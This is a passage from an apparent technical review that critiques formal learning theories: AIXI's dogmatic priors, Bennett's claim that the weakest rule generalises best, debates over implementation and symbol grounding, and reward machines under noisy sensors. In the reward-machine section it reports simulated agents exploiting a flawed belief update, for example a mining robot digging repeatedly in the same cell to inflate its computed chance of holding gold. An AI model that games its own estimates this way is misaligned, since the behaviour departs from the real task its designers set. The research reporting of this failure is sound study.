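If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, AIXI is 99 per cent sure that leaving would be disastrous, and it stays on the charger as long as it expects a value above 0.01 there. Staying never provides evidence against this belief, because the agent sees exactly what it would see in a harmless environment. Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. With such a prior, AIXI can keep predicting only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, worse than random guessing.

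Requiring that a machine and an ordinary one be able to simulate each other with short extra programs would exclude fewer such machines than one might hope. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to simulate the ordinary one. The requirement also depends on someone deciding which machine counts as ordinary. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, and that with a suitable machine even doing nothing is almost optimal.

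Bennett sees this as a sign of a wider mistake, which he illustrates with three functions. Let $f_1$ be a piece of software, $f_2$ the interpreter that runs it and $f_3$ the world. The result is $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, so nobody can judge how well $f_1$ will perform without knowing $f_2$. For example, a perfect program for avoiding puddles will steer a robot into them if someone has swapped the wires to its left and right wheels. Bennett calls the habit of treating software as a separate mind *computational dualism*, after Descartes, who held that a non-physical mind acts on the body through the pineal gland. His alternative is $f_2(f_3(f_1))$, where $f_2$ now stands for the laws of nature and the mind is part of the world they govern.

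The wiring example is sound, but AIXI's problem is different. The universal machine in the proof is part of the definition of AIXI's initial beliefs, not the hardware that runs AIXI, so a robot with a dogmatic prior would stay on its charger even if its hardware ran the program perfectly. Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to a lack of exploration, because the agent has to start collecting rewards before it has learned enough to correct its prior. Extra exploration can help, although one method they discuss takes actions that the agent itself considers very damaging or dangerous. Their result shows that a claim of optimality can depend on an unstated choice of language, but not that separating software from hardware causes the problem.

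Bennett then proposes his own upper bound. He defines a vocabulary's *utility* for a task as the largest value of $|E_\pi| - |O|$ among the correct rules. The most intelligent choice is the vocabulary with the highest utility, together with the weakest correct rule in it. The proposal relies on his theorem that weaker rules are more likely to generalise, which assumes all tasks are equally likely.

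Utility is highest when the vocabulary is $P$, the set of all declarative programs. The four-state robot would then have 16 facts and 942 statements, or 256 facts and about $2.7 \times 10^{39}$ statements with one more sensor bit. Bennett accepts that this upper bound is unattainable in practice, since people can only build machines with finite vocabularies, and a very large vocabulary could make tasks intractable.

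He infers that artificial general intelligence will be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed. The bound does support "more limited", at least compared with an agent that no one could build. But it is weak evidence for "safer", because a machine could fall far short of the bound and still be much more capable than people, who also have finite bodies.

### Who chooses the words

In a language with few enough possible statements, a program can find the best rule by checking them all. Bennett already admitted in the 2021 paper on symbol emergence that this only moves the difficulty of building a general intelligence into the design of the language.

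That design can greatly affect what the cup robot learns. From the example in which it stopped on a wet reading, the robot can infer either *stop* or "*reads-wet*, *stop*". Bennett's learner prefers the weaker rule, *stop*, so the robot would never move again.

Another example doesn't solve this. Suppose the designer adds a fact for a dry reading and shows the robot driving on a dry floor. The two correct outputs, "*reads-wet*, *stop*" and "*reads-dry*, *drive*", have no fact in common. A correct rule would have to be part of both. Only the empty statement is, and it allows every output, so the task has no correct rule in this vocabulary.

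Suppose the designer goes back to three facts and replaces *stop* with *careful*, which is true in every state except 11, where the robot drives on a wet reading. There are now seven statements. The correct output for the original example becomes "*reads-wet*, *careful*", which, like the old output, is true only in state 10. The weakest correct rule is *careful*, which lets the robot drive whenever the sensor reads dry. The sensor, motor and example are unchanged, but this robot behaves sensibly because the designer put the right rule into its vocabulary as a single fact.

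Bennett's measure of utility ranks the better vocabulary higher here, giving *careful* a score of 2 and *stop* a score of 1. But the designer could also have chosen a fact that is true only in states 10 and 01. Although this vocabulary also scores 2, its weakest correct rule forbids the robot to rest on a dry floor. To choose between the two vocabularies that score 2, the designer has to know what the robot should do when its sensor reads dry, which is what she hoped the robot would learn.

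Bennett grants that an abstraction layer already serves some goals better than others, and compares this to the way evolution fits organisms to their environments. Natural selection produces that fit in animals over many generations, but for a household robot, somebody has to design a suitable layer or build a process that produces one.

Large vocabularies are also hard to search. If any combination of $n$ facts can be true together, there are $2^n$ statements:

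| Independent facts | Statements |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 100 | about $1.27 \times 10^{30}$ |

A robot doesn't have to store every statement, because it can build one from its facts when needed. If the facts are independent, it doesn't have to count the members of a statement's extension either, because a statement of $k$ facts has an extension of size $2^{n-k}$. But real facts constrain one another, as *drive* and *stop* do, so the robot has to work out which combinations are possible. Bennett recommends looking for high utility with as few facts as possible. The example with *careful* suggests that this is feasible if someone already knows which facts matter.

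### Could a rock run the program?

Any set of states, however arbitrary, counts as a declarative program. Hilary Putnam used this freedom in 1988 to argue that ordinary objects such as rocks implement every finite automaton, and John Searle argued for a similar conclusion in 1990. If they are right, it means nothing to say that a robot physically implements a language, because its charger and the carpet implement it too.

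Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains Putnam's construction with an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Over seven minutes it goes through ABABABA. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so the sets of states it passes through in each minute, $s_1$ to $s_7$, don't overlap. If we define $a$ as "$s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$" and $b$ as "$s_2$, $s_4$ or $s_6$", the rock goes through $abababa$, as the automaton requires.

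Chalmers replies that the rock only happened to go through this sequence. To implement the automaton, it would have to move from $a$ to $b$ whenever it was in $a$, however it got there, but on a slightly warmer afternoon it might have ended up in some other state. It would also need physical counterparts for states that the automaton did not enter during those seven minutes. Similarly, a robot's controller must be set up to respond correctly to a leak, even if no leak occurs.

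He then weakens his own reply. An object that contains a clock and a dial meets both requirements for any automaton without inputs. The clock makes the sequence reliable, and each dial setting provides a spare sequence for states that have not come up. Inputs make the requirements harder to meet, but an object with a dial and a complete record of its inputs still implements every automaton with the same outward behaviour. For example, a machine might check whether each input is a prime number but always output 0. A device that only outputs 0 would also implement this machine if it had a dial and a record of its inputs.

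Chalmers therefore turns to automata whose states have several components, like the squares on a Turing machine's tape. A physical system implements one only if each component corresponds to a separate region of the system and the regions affect one another as the automaton specifies. This condition is much harder for a rock to meet, because its regions would have to interact in the right way for every combination of states and inputs.

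Bishop (2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, arguing that over a finite period every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton, meaning the states the automaton goes through on a particular run. A rock might implement the trace of one delivery without being a delivery robot, because a task specification also has to define what counts as correct on runs that never took place.

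Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the requirement about causes more generally. They compare a detailed causal model $\mathcal{L}$ of a physical system with a simpler model $\mathcal{H}$ of a computation. A map $\tau$ translates detailed states into simple ones, and a map $\omega$ translates interventions on the system into interventions on the computation. For every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers, they require

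$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

Suppose $\mathcal{H}$ is the rule that *wet* makes the robot stop, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the neural network that controls the robot. An engineer could force the activity pattern that corresponds to *wet* onto the network while the floor is dry. If the network implements the rule, the robot stops. Usually no neuron or set of neurons corresponds to *wet*, so Geiger and colleagues let the engineer first describe the network's activity in different variables. For a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, rotating the axes was enough to reveal the expected steps.

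But if the engineer can use any new variables she likes, the triviality problem returns. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can match any neural network perfectly. In its experiments, even networks with random weights matched the algorithms almost perfectly. As Geiger and colleagues explain, the theorem assumes that a network already gives the right outputs, has enough room for the algorithm and loses little information between layers.

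They nevertheless keep their definition of implementation, and add that some true claims of implementation explain little. A useful claim should predict what the system will do with new inputs. If a pattern for *wet* controls the robot on the bathroom tiles used to find the pattern but not on kitchen tiles, it predicts the robot's behaviour poorly. They expect the right limits on translation to differ between kinds of system, so there may be no general rule that excludes every contrived case.

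Bennett's definitions contain no transitions or interventions. Under them, Putnam's $a$ and $b$ are valid declarative programs, and a vocabulary can consist of just those two. Bennett accepts this, since he holds that everything is a computational system and that any set of programs can define an abstraction layer. Statements in such a vocabulary are still true or false, because whether the rock is in $a$ is a physical fact. But the definitions leave open what makes a vocabulary *this robot's* vocabulary. Bennett suggests using all the programs that concern one particular computer, but he doesn't define "concern". The test used by Geiger and colleagues could help. Under that test, a fact would belong to the robot's vocabulary only if changing it by hand altered the robot's behaviour as the rule predicts.

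### Facts about floors and facts about bits

In a footnote to his paper on weak hypotheses, Bennett writes that this way of representing formulas "addresses the symbol grounding problem". The claim has some basis, because whether a statement is true depends only on the state of the world. Nobody has to interpret it, and the conventions about voltages no longer matter.

However, the new definitions connect the robot to the floor no better than perceptual symbols did. Let *wet* be the set of all states in which the floor under the robot is wet. This fact could be part of a vocabulary even if the robot had no means of detecting it. The user needs it to agree with *reads-wet*, which in Bennett's notation means

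$$\textit{reads-wet} \subseteq \textit{wet} \quad\text{and}\quad \textit{wet} \subseteq \textit{reads-wet}.$$

If a polished tile can set the bit, *reads-wet* contains a state that *wet* does not, and there are false alarms. The robot can also drive into a puddle if a dead sensor misses it, because that state is in *wet* but not in *reads-wet*. The notation can express the exact condition a grounded symbol would need to meet, but whether it holds depends on the sensor and the flat. The cup raises the same difficulty, because a bit that physically registers when the gripper closes on something eight centimetres wide will also be set by a jam jar.

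Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for a state to represent a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses this information for its task, and the state can misrepresent the property. *Reads-wet* meets the third condition only if something makes the floor the standard of correctness. In Bennett's framework, the set of correct outputs must provide that standard, and it is part of the task from the start. His formalism therefore gives the symbols exact truth conditions, but whoever supplies the vocabulary and the correct outputs must still answer Harnad's question of how a machine could come to pick out wet floors.

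The task theory that Thórisson and colleagues outlined in 2016 makes this gap easier to see. They define a world as a set of variables with a range of values for each, an initial state, relations that always hold, and *dynamics*, the functions that turn one state into the next. An agent's body is two lists of these variables, those its controller can read and those it can set. Sensors and actuators are therefore physical objects in the world. The water on the floor and the moisture bit are separate variables connected by the dynamics, so an engineer can model a dirty sensor by changing the dynamics and then calculate the effect on the task.

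Because even deliberation uses time and energy, Thórisson and colleagues include the deadline and the energy budget in the task itself. In their example, an agent has to drive a distance of 8 without friction in under 5 seconds, starting with 10 joules and ending with some left. At full power, it spends all its energy in the first second, then coasts and reaches the target after 2.863 seconds. At 0.15 joules per second, it keeps 8.52 joules but takes 9.865 seconds. Neither run meets both limits, but at a constant 1.2 joules per second the agent arrives after about 4.9 seconds with about 4 joules left.

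By Bennett's definition, the cup robot completes its task if it selects "*reads-wet*, *stop*", even if it takes ten seconds and is standing in the puddle by then. A designer can add facts about elapsed time to the vocabulary, but the definition doesn't require it. Thórisson and colleagues would count the delay as part of the task. But they deliberately leave the agent's mind out of their theory, so they don't explain how a controller could learn to treat a bit as a sign of water. They also presented their theory only as a start, and wrote that a complete one did not exist yet.

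## Choosing the weakest rule, 2023 to 2026

A robot that learns its task from examples has to choose among the rules that fit them. For instance, "stop" and "stop on a wet reading" both fit a single example of stopping on a wet reading. A common choice is the shortest rule. In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, Bennett argues that the learner should choose the weakest rule instead. He claims to prove that the weakest rule is the most likely to be right about unseen cases, but the proof counts tasks in a way that doesn't match his definition of a task.

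### Short rules and weak rules

The preference for short rules comes from Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations. The *minimum description length* principle makes simplicity measurable by treating shorter descriptions as simpler. In Bennett's formalism, the length $|\pi|$ of a rule $\pi$ is the number of facts in it, and its weakness is $|E_\pi|$, the number of possible statements that contain it.

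Dropping a fact from a rule makes it shorter and weaker. If the facts in a vocabulary can be true in any combination, weakness depends only on length, so the shortest rule is also the weakest. The shortest and weakest rules can differ only if some facts exclude others.

Here is a case, not from Bennett's paper, in which they do differ. The largest sets of facts that can be true together are $\{p,q,r\}$, $\{x,q\}$, $\{x,r\}$ and $\{q,r,t,u\}$. The task has two situations, $\{p,q,r\}$ and $\{x\}$, and the only correct decision is $\{p,q,r\}$. (The definition allows a situation with no correct decision.) The possible decisions are the statements that contain a situation, namely $\{p,q,r\}$, $\{x\}$, $\{x,q\}$ and $\{x,r\}$. A correct rule must be part of the first and of none of the others. Neither $q$ nor $r$ is enough alone, because each can also occur with $x$. That leaves five correct rules:

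| Rule | Length | Statements that contain it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{p\}$ | 1 | $\{p\}$, $\{p,q\}$, $\{p,r\}$, $\{p,q,r\}$ | 4 |
| $\{q,r\}$ | 2 | $\{q,r\}$, $\{p,q,r\}$, $\{q,r,t\}$, $\{q,r,u\}$, $\{q,r,t,u\}$ | 5 |
| $\{p,q\}$ | 2 | $\{p,q\}$, $\{p,q,r\}$ | 2 |
| $\{p,r\}$ | 2 | $\{p,r\}$, $\{p,q,r\}$ | 2 |
| $\{p,q,r\}$ | 3 | $\{p,q,r\}$ | 1 |

The shortest rule is $\{p\}$, but the weakest is $\{q,r\}$.

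Bennett's example doesn't work as printed. It lists six possible statements but omits some of their parts, which his definition also counts as possible statements. With these added, his task has no correct rule. He is still right that the shortest rule and the weakest rule can differ.

### What the propositions claim

Bennett describes learning as a step from a *child* task to a *parent* task. The parent has all the child's situations and at least one more, and its correct decisions include all of the child's. The examples make up the child, and the parent is the task the designer has in mind. The learner picks a rule that is correct for the child, and the rule *generalises* if it is also correct for the parent. A *proxy* is any score for choosing among the rules that are correct for the child, such as length or weakness.

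He then states three propositions, all of which assume that every task in the vocabulary is equally likely:

1. Choosing the weakest correct rule is sufficient to maximise the probability of generalising.
2. It is also necessary.
3. Choosing the shortest correct rule is neither.

He sums up the result as "Explanations should be no more specific than necessary", and names this Bennett's Razor.

The first proof looks at the statements that contain none of the child's situations. Call this set $U$. The examples do not show which of these statements are correct decisions in the parent task. Bennett takes the number of possible parent tasks to be $2^{|U|}$, the number of subsets of $U$. He takes the number for which $\pi$ is correct to be the number of subsets of $U \cap E_\pi$, which gives

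$$P(\pi \text{ generalises}) = \frac{2^{|U \cap E_\pi|}}{2^{|U|}}.$$

All rules that are correct for the child permit the same decisions outside $U$. A weaker rule therefore permits more statements in $U$, which makes this fraction larger.

### Counting the parents of a small task

This can be checked by hand for the wet-sensor robot, which has only six statements about *reads-wet*, *drive* and *stop*. Let the child be the robot's task of stopping on a wet reading, for which the correct rules were *stop*, with weakness 2, and "*reads-wet*, *stop*", with weakness 1.

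Bennett defines a rule as correct for a task only if the decisions it permits in the task's situations are *exactly* the correct ones. Suppose a parent task adds the situation *stop*. The rule *stop* permits two decisions there, "*stop*" and "*reads-wet*, *stop*", so it is correct for the parent in which both are correct. The longer rule permits only the second, so it is correct for the parent in which only that decision is correct. Each rule fits one parent, so neither has an advantage if all tasks are equally likely.

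The same is true for any other choice of situations. Once they are fixed, a rule permits one set of decisions and is correct only for the task whose correct decisions are that set. The parent's situations here must include *reads-wet* and at least one of the other five statements, but the definition does not allow all five, so there are 30 possible choices. Each rule is therefore correct for 30 parent tasks. Bennett's formula instead gives *stop* a probability of 2/8 and the longer rule 1/8.

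So if all tasks, as he defines them, are equally likely, weakness makes no difference to the chance of generalising. This also undermines the second proposition. Its proof that the largest extension is best relies on the fact that a rule can be correct for the parent only if its extension is at least as large as the set of correct decisions. But a rule with a large enough extension can still permit the wrong decisions.

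Bennett also concludes, correctly, that no other proxy does at least as well as weakness in every case and better in at least one. By this count, though, the same holds for description length, or for choosing the correct rule that comes first alphabetically. Every correct rule fits the same number of parents, so no proxy can gain in one case without losing in another.

His formula is right for a different notion of task, in which the unseen part is only a list of further decisions that the rule must *permit*, and every possible list is equally likely. In the robot's case, $U$ contains the empty statement, *drive* and *stop*, which form eight possible lists. The rule *stop* satisfies two of them, the empty list and the one that contains only *stop*. The longer rule permits nothing in $U$, so it satisfies only the empty list. The two rules therefore have probabilities of 2/8 and 1/8 of satisfying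 the list, as in the formula.

With tasks of this kind, the theorem is true almost by definition, because a rule that permits more is less likely to forbid something it should allow. However, a rule is not penalized for permitting a wrong decision in a new situation, which is the error that matters most to a user who said "never enter a wet area".

### The repair in the thesis

In his doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines*, Bennett (2025) credits Nora Belrose with pointing out that he had miscounted the tasks. He calls this a significant error and adds several steps to the proof. He now treats two tasks as equivalent if they have the same correct decisions, even if their situations differ. He also gives each rule a *policy task*, whose correct decisions are everything in the rule's extension. The parent the learner is looking for is then either the policy task of some correct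 rule or a child of one. The formula stays the same but is now supposed to count non-equivalent parents.

This helps in the robot's case, where the 30 parents that fit *stop* have two different sets of correct decisions between them, while the 30 that fit the longer rule all share one. If each set of correct decisions is equally likely, *stop* is twice as likely to generalise as the longer rule.

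But the new count is also wrong in general. If a statement is a possible decision, so is every longer statement that contains it, and a rule that permits the shorter one also permits the longer ones. Not every subset of the rule's extension can therefore be a parent's set of correct decisions, so $2^{|U \cap E_\pi|}$ is often too high.

The error can even reverse the result. Suppose $p$ can be true with $q$ or with any one of five other facts, while $q$ can be true with $p$ or with any combination of three further facts. Another fact, $x$, is never true with any of them. The situations are $\{p,q\}$ and $\{x\}$, and only $\{p,q\}$ is correct. The rules $\{p\}$ and $\{q\}$ both fit, and $\{q\}$ is weaker:

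| | Rule $\{p\}$ | Rule $\{q\}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | 7 | 9 |
| Non-equivalent parents according to the formula | 64 | 256 |
| Non-equivalent parents by direct count | 33 | 20 |

For $\{p\}$, a parent can count as correct any selection of the five statements that pair $p$ with another fact, which gives 32 sets. One more set also includes $\{p\}$ itself, for a total of 33. For $\{q\}$, the longer statements overlap, and including a short one brings in all the longer ones that contain it, so there are only 20 sets. The stronger rule, $\{p\}$, is therefore correct for more parents.

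The revised proof also assumes that any rule correct for a parent is correct for all its children. But the definition lets a child leave out some of the parent's correct decisions even when they are possible in the child's situations. A rule that permits those decisions is then incorrect for the child.

### Are all tasks equally likely?

Even if the theorem were proved for a suitable notion of task, it would still assume that all tasks are equally likely, and Bennett needs a reason for that assumption. In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett (2024) argues that the environment makes only one value judgement, whether something exists, and is otherwise impartial between goals. He represents this impartiality with a uniform distribution. In the thesis he adds that any other distribution would be an unnecessary assumption.

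But one has to decide what to be impartial between. Uniform distributions over tasks, sets of correct decisions, and lists of required decisions gave three different comparisons above. Choosing one of these distributions is an assumption too, as is choosing the vocabulary.

The tasks that people give robots are also far from uniform. If the correct responses to a wet kitchen and a wet bathroom were independent, examples from the bathroom would be useless in the kitchen. This is the usual lesson of *no free lunch* theorems, which show that no learner beats another on unseen cases when performance is averaged over every possible task. Bennett accepts that another proxy may do better on "cherry-picked" combinations of child and parent. Household errands may well be such combinations.

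The 2023 paper extends the formula to a learner with no examples. Each statement $l$ in the language $L$ gets the probability $2^{|E_l|}/2^{|L|}$. This is highest for the empty rule, which permits everything, and Bennett comments that a learner with no information should assume nothing. He also claims that the probabilities of mutually exclusive statements add up to 1, where two statements exclude each other if neither contains the other. The robot's facts are a counterexample. *Reads-wet* gets 8/64, and *drive* and *stop* get 4/64 each, so the three add up to 1/4.

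The usual alternative is to assume that simple hypotheses are more likely. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) finds no serious foundation for that belief and calls the word "simplicity" rather vague. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) examines a problem close to reading a person's intentions, in which an observer tries to explain someone's behaviour as a reward function plus a way of planning. For any reasonable explanation, there is another of comparable complexity with exactly the opposite reward, so an observer who prefers short explanations can't reliably tell whether the person wants something or wants to avoid it. Both results support Bennett's doubts about choosing short rules, but neither is evidence for choosing weak ones.

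### Adding and multiplying with eight bits

Bennett also compared the two proxies in an experiment on binary addition and multiplication. Each correct case was a string of eight bits, with four of input followed by four of output. For example, 10110101 stands for 2 + 3 = 5. Four input bits allow only 16 cases per operation.

In each trial, the program picked one of the eight positions and hid the bit there in all 16 strings. It then took between 4 and 14 of the complete strings as examples, and searched for the weakest rule and the shortest rule that fitted them. A rule counted as generalising if it restored exactly the right set of 16 strings. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples, with fewer trials for the larger numbers because those trials took longer. The table gives the share of trials in which each rule generalised, with 95 per cent intervals.

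| Operation | Examples | Weakest rule | Shortest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | .11 ± .039 | .10 ± .037 |
| Addition | 10 | .27 ± .064 | .13 ± .048 |
| Addition | 14 | .68 ± .106 | .24 ± .097 |
| Multiplication | 6 | .05 ± .026 | .01 ± .011 |
| Multiplication | 10 | .16 ± .045 | .08 ± .034 |
| Multiplication | 14 | .46 ± .061 | .21 ± .050 |

For addition with 6 examples, there is no real difference. In the other five settings the intervals do not overlap, although for multiplication with 10 examples they almost touch. The gaps are clearest at 14 examples, where only two of the 16 cases were new. A program that memorised the 14 strings and guessed each of the two missing bits at random would get both additions right a quarter of the time. The shortest rule did no better than that, so it was a weak baseline in this setting. With 10 examples, the same method would succeed less than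 2 per cent of the time, and both rules did much better.

The paper correctly reports that the weakest rule generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the shortest. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* and *A Formal Theory of Optimal Learning with Experimental Results* (Bennett, 2025), a two-page summary of the thesis, both misstate this as a "110 – 500% improvement". The improvement was 10 per cent at the low end, from .10 to .11, and 400 per cent at the high end, from .01 to .05. The 400 per cent figure is also the least certain, because a rate of .01 means that the shortest rule succeeded in at most three trials.

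Bennett also measured the average share of the 16 correct strings that each rule permitted. For addition with 6 examples, the weakest rule permitted 75 per cent and the shortest 48 per cent. This measure does not penalise wrong strings, so a rule that permitted every possible string would score 100 per cent. It favours weak rules by design and is poor evidence that they are better.

It is also unclear how much of the result is due to weakness. According to the paper, the possible statements were all the expressions about the eight bits in propositional logic. As with the bell agent, the weakest of these would allow any response in unseen cases, so it could never restore exactly the right 16 strings from 6 examples. Yet the weakest rule did so in 11 per cent of trials. Something in the vocabulary or the search must therefore have restricted the choice of rules, and that restriction may account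 for much of the result.

In the experiment, which used one program and two small arithmetic tasks, choosing the weakest available rule usually worked better than choosing the shortest. The experiment doesn't test the theorem, because addition and multiplication were picked by hand rather than sampled uniformly. It also doesn't show what would happen with camera images, noisy labels or more than 16 cases. The thesis reprints the same results, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by 2026.

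### The Apperception Engine

Bennett uses weakness to explain the success of the Apperception Engine, a program by Richard Evans and colleagues at DeepMind. The program looks for rules that explain a sequence of observations, and its hypotheses often generalise. According to Bennett, Evans derived its restrictions on what counts as a rule from a formal version of Kant's philosophy. The engine uses a language tailored to the sequences it handles and considers only *universally quantified* rules, which apply to all objects of a kind.

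In Bennett's view, tailoring the language means choosing a good vocabulary, and allowing only universal rules ensures that the hypotheses are weak. But the engine then can't represent a task if no universal rule in its language describes it.

The first half of this explanation is plausible, since a suitable vocabulary can make a rule much easier to find. The second half conflicts with an example in the same paper. Bennett gives "all things are blue crabs" as a simple statement that isn't weak. It is universally quantified and extremely strong, so being universal doesn't make a rule weak. Unlike a list of observations, a universal rule applies to objects the learner has not seen, which may be enough to explain why the engine generalises. Bennett did not measure the weakness of the engine's hypotheses or compare them with shorter ones.

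He similarly suggests that language models may be prone to fabrication because their developers minimise prediction error instead of maximising weakness. He offers this as a direction for research and has no results for it.

### Why short rules often work

If length doesn't matter, Bennett has to explain why short hypotheses often do well in practice. In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, he argues that weakness is a *confounder*, a hidden common cause. For example, people who travel by ambulance die more often than others, mainly because serious injuries lead to both ambulance rides and deaths. Bennett thinks that weak rules generalise, and that evolution and other goal-directed processes give them short forms because a finite body can store only so much. Short rules then do well because they tend to be weak. In his 2025 survey, *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett therefore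 accepts that a designer can pursue both simplicity and weakness.

The argument requires length to be a property of a rule's form and weakness a property of its function. To show that length depends only on form, Bennett considers a vocabulary that contains every possible fact. For any rule, this vocabulary contains a single fact that is true in exactly the same states. He concludes that the rule and the fact have the same extension, so every rule can have length 1 without becoming weaker or stronger.

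But two statements that are true in the same states can have different extensions under his definition. Suppose the wet-sensor robot gets a fourth fact, *halted-wet*, which is true only when the sensor reads wet and the motor is not running. The rule "*reads-wet*, *stop*" is true in exactly the same state, so the two rules describe the same behaviour. *Halted-wet* can stand alone or with *reads-wet*, *stop* or both, so its extension has four members. The extension of "*reads-wet*, *stop*" has only two, because only *halted-wet* can be added to it, so *halted-wet* is twice as weak.

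Weakness therefore depends on how a rule is written as well as on what it allows. Bennett criticizes length for the same dependence on form. Counting the states in which a rule is true would avoid this problem, but his proofs rely on counting statements.

### One rule for two labels

Simmons (2024), in *A Reply to "Is Complexity an Illusion?"*, raises a more practical objection. He wants to represent the policy "If the input is red, predict 'red'. If the input is blue, predict 'blue'." Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the facts that the box is red and that it is blue, and $f_3$ and $f_4$ the labels "red" and "blue". The inputs are $\{f_1\}$ and $\{f_2\}$, and the correct outputs are $\{f_1,f_3\}$ and $\{f_2,f_4\}$. In his example, any combination of the four facts is possible, which gives 16 candidate rules. He proves that none of them is correct and also checks them with a program.

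Part of the problem is how Simmons wrote the task. A rule that permits $\{f_1,f_3\}$ also permits longer statements that contain it, such as $\{f_1,f_2,f_3\}$, which he does not count as correct. Counting them as correct solves this part, but the main problem remains, which is that $\{f_1,f_3\}$ and $\{f_2,f_4\}$ have no fact in common. The example of the robot that should stop on a wet floor and drive on a dry one had the same problem.

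Bennett replies in the thesis that a task with two classes is the parent of two tasks with one class each, and that a designer can add a fact to tell the classes apart. For one rule to cover both classes, the added fact would have to be something like "the label matches the colour", and the designer would then have put the answer into the vocabulary, as with the robot's fact *careful*.

Simmons suggests letting a policy be a *set* of statements, one for each class. With the longer outputs included, the set of $\{f_1,f_3\}$ and $\{f_2,f_4\}$ is a correct policy for his task. But weakness then becomes a poor guide to new cases. Suppose a box can also be green, which excludes red and blue, and the examples include no green boxes. Adding the statement "the box is green" to the policy makes it weaker without changing its decisions about red and blue boxes. The weakest policy therefore includes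 that statement and permits any label for a green box.

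## Learning what the symbols of a task refer to, 2022 to 2026

A correct rule doesn't help a robot that misreads the facts the rule depends on. Suppose the rule is "never enter a wet area", and the robot's detector gives the correct value of *wet* 95 per cent of the time, on wet and dry floors alike. If its errors are independent from step to step, it has a $0.95^{50} \approx 0.077$ chance of reporting no water during fifty dry steps. A program that checks $\Box\,\neg\mathit{wet}$ with this detector would therefore reject about 92 per cent of fifty-step runs that stayed dry. It would also reject 99.6 per cent of fifty-step runs with one wet step, so a rejection is almost no evidence that the robot entered a wet area. To pass 95 per cent of the dry runs, the detector would have to be right on about 99.9 per cent of dry steps.

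These results depend heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose instead that all the errors come from a smeared lens, which makes every reading wrong in 5 per cent of runs and none in the others. The detector is as accurate per step as before. The program fails only 5 per cent of dry runs, but the chance of missing ten wet steps in a row rises from about one in ten trillion to 5 per cent.

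### A probability for each automaton state

An automaton that has moved to *failed* because of a false alarm cannot move back. The usual remedy is to keep a probability for each of its states. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, start from two properties of each sensor. Its *sensitivity* is the chance that it detects something that is there, and its *specificity* is the chance that it stays silent when there is nothing to detect. Bayes' rule then turns a reading into a probability. If both properties are 0.95 and 2 per cent of steps are wet, a wet reading means that the floor is wet with probability

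$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.02}{0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} \approx 0.28.$$

So after its first wet reading, the cup robot should put a probability of about 0.28 on *failed* and 0.72 on *fetching*. In general, let $b_t(q)$ be the probability of automaton state $q$ after step $t$, and $P_t(\sigma)$ the probability of label $\sigma$ at that step. If $\delta(q', \sigma)$ is the state that follows $q'$ on label $\sigma$, the simplest update is

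$$b_t(q) = \sum_{q',\,\sigma\,:\,\delta(q',\sigma)=q} b_{t-1}(q')\,P_t(\sigma).$$

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024; first a workshop paper in 2022) shows that this update can give badly wrong probabilities. Its example is a mining robot that has to bring gold to a depot but can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. If the robot digs in a cell with an estimated 30 per cent chance of containing gold, the update correctly gives a 30 per cent chance that it now has some. If it digs there again, the update gives 51 per cent, and after $k$ digs it gives $1 - 0.7^k$. But the cell either contains gold or doesn't, so the probability should stay at 30 per cent. A robot trained with this update learned to dig in the same place repeatedly until its computed probability of having gold was high.

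A simulated cleaning robot made the same mistake, often staying in the foyer, where it couldn't see the kitchen. At each step it gave every chore a small chance of already being done, and these chances added up until it believed the kitchen was clean. A simulated car that acted only on the most likely label had a different problem. Its only camera faced forward, and it often reversed through red lights because it couldn't see them and had no way to represent its uncertainty.

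Li and colleagues prove that, when the agent sees only part of its surroundings, even a perfect model of each step's label can't always give the right belief about the automaton's state. Separate probabilities don't show which uncertainties have the same source. They therefore train a network to predict the automaton's state from everything the agent has observed so far. Agents that used this network performed almost as well as agents with the true labels in all four test environments, whereas agents with a memory but no automaton made little progress.

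Training the network takes a lot of labelled experience. In each of the three larger environments, it learned from 2,000 episodes in which the simulator marked the true automaton states. It also works for only one automaton, so a new instruction would need new training. A general-purpose model might make labels easier to obtain. On the driving task, GPT-4o judged the propositions from images nearly as well as a network trained for the purpose. But these are per-step judgements, so a program that combines them still has to deal with shared errors.

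Parać and colleagues take on a harder problem, in which the agent must also find the automaton. The agent favours automata with short descriptions and penalises them for each run they get wrong, so it has the preference for short rules that Bennett criticises. It searches again whenever it encounters a run that the current automaton probably wouldn't accept. In the journal version of October 2026, *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, such agents did about as well as agents with handwritten automata and better than recurrent networks, which learn their own summary of the past. However, the 2024 version makes the generous assumption that the agent always learns for certain whether a run succeeded, even though its sensors are noisy.

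### Learning symbols from rewards

*Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) does not require a pre-built symbol detector, unlike approaches that assume known detector error rates. The agent receives the automaton for its task, raw observations and rewards, but is not told which observations go with which symbols.

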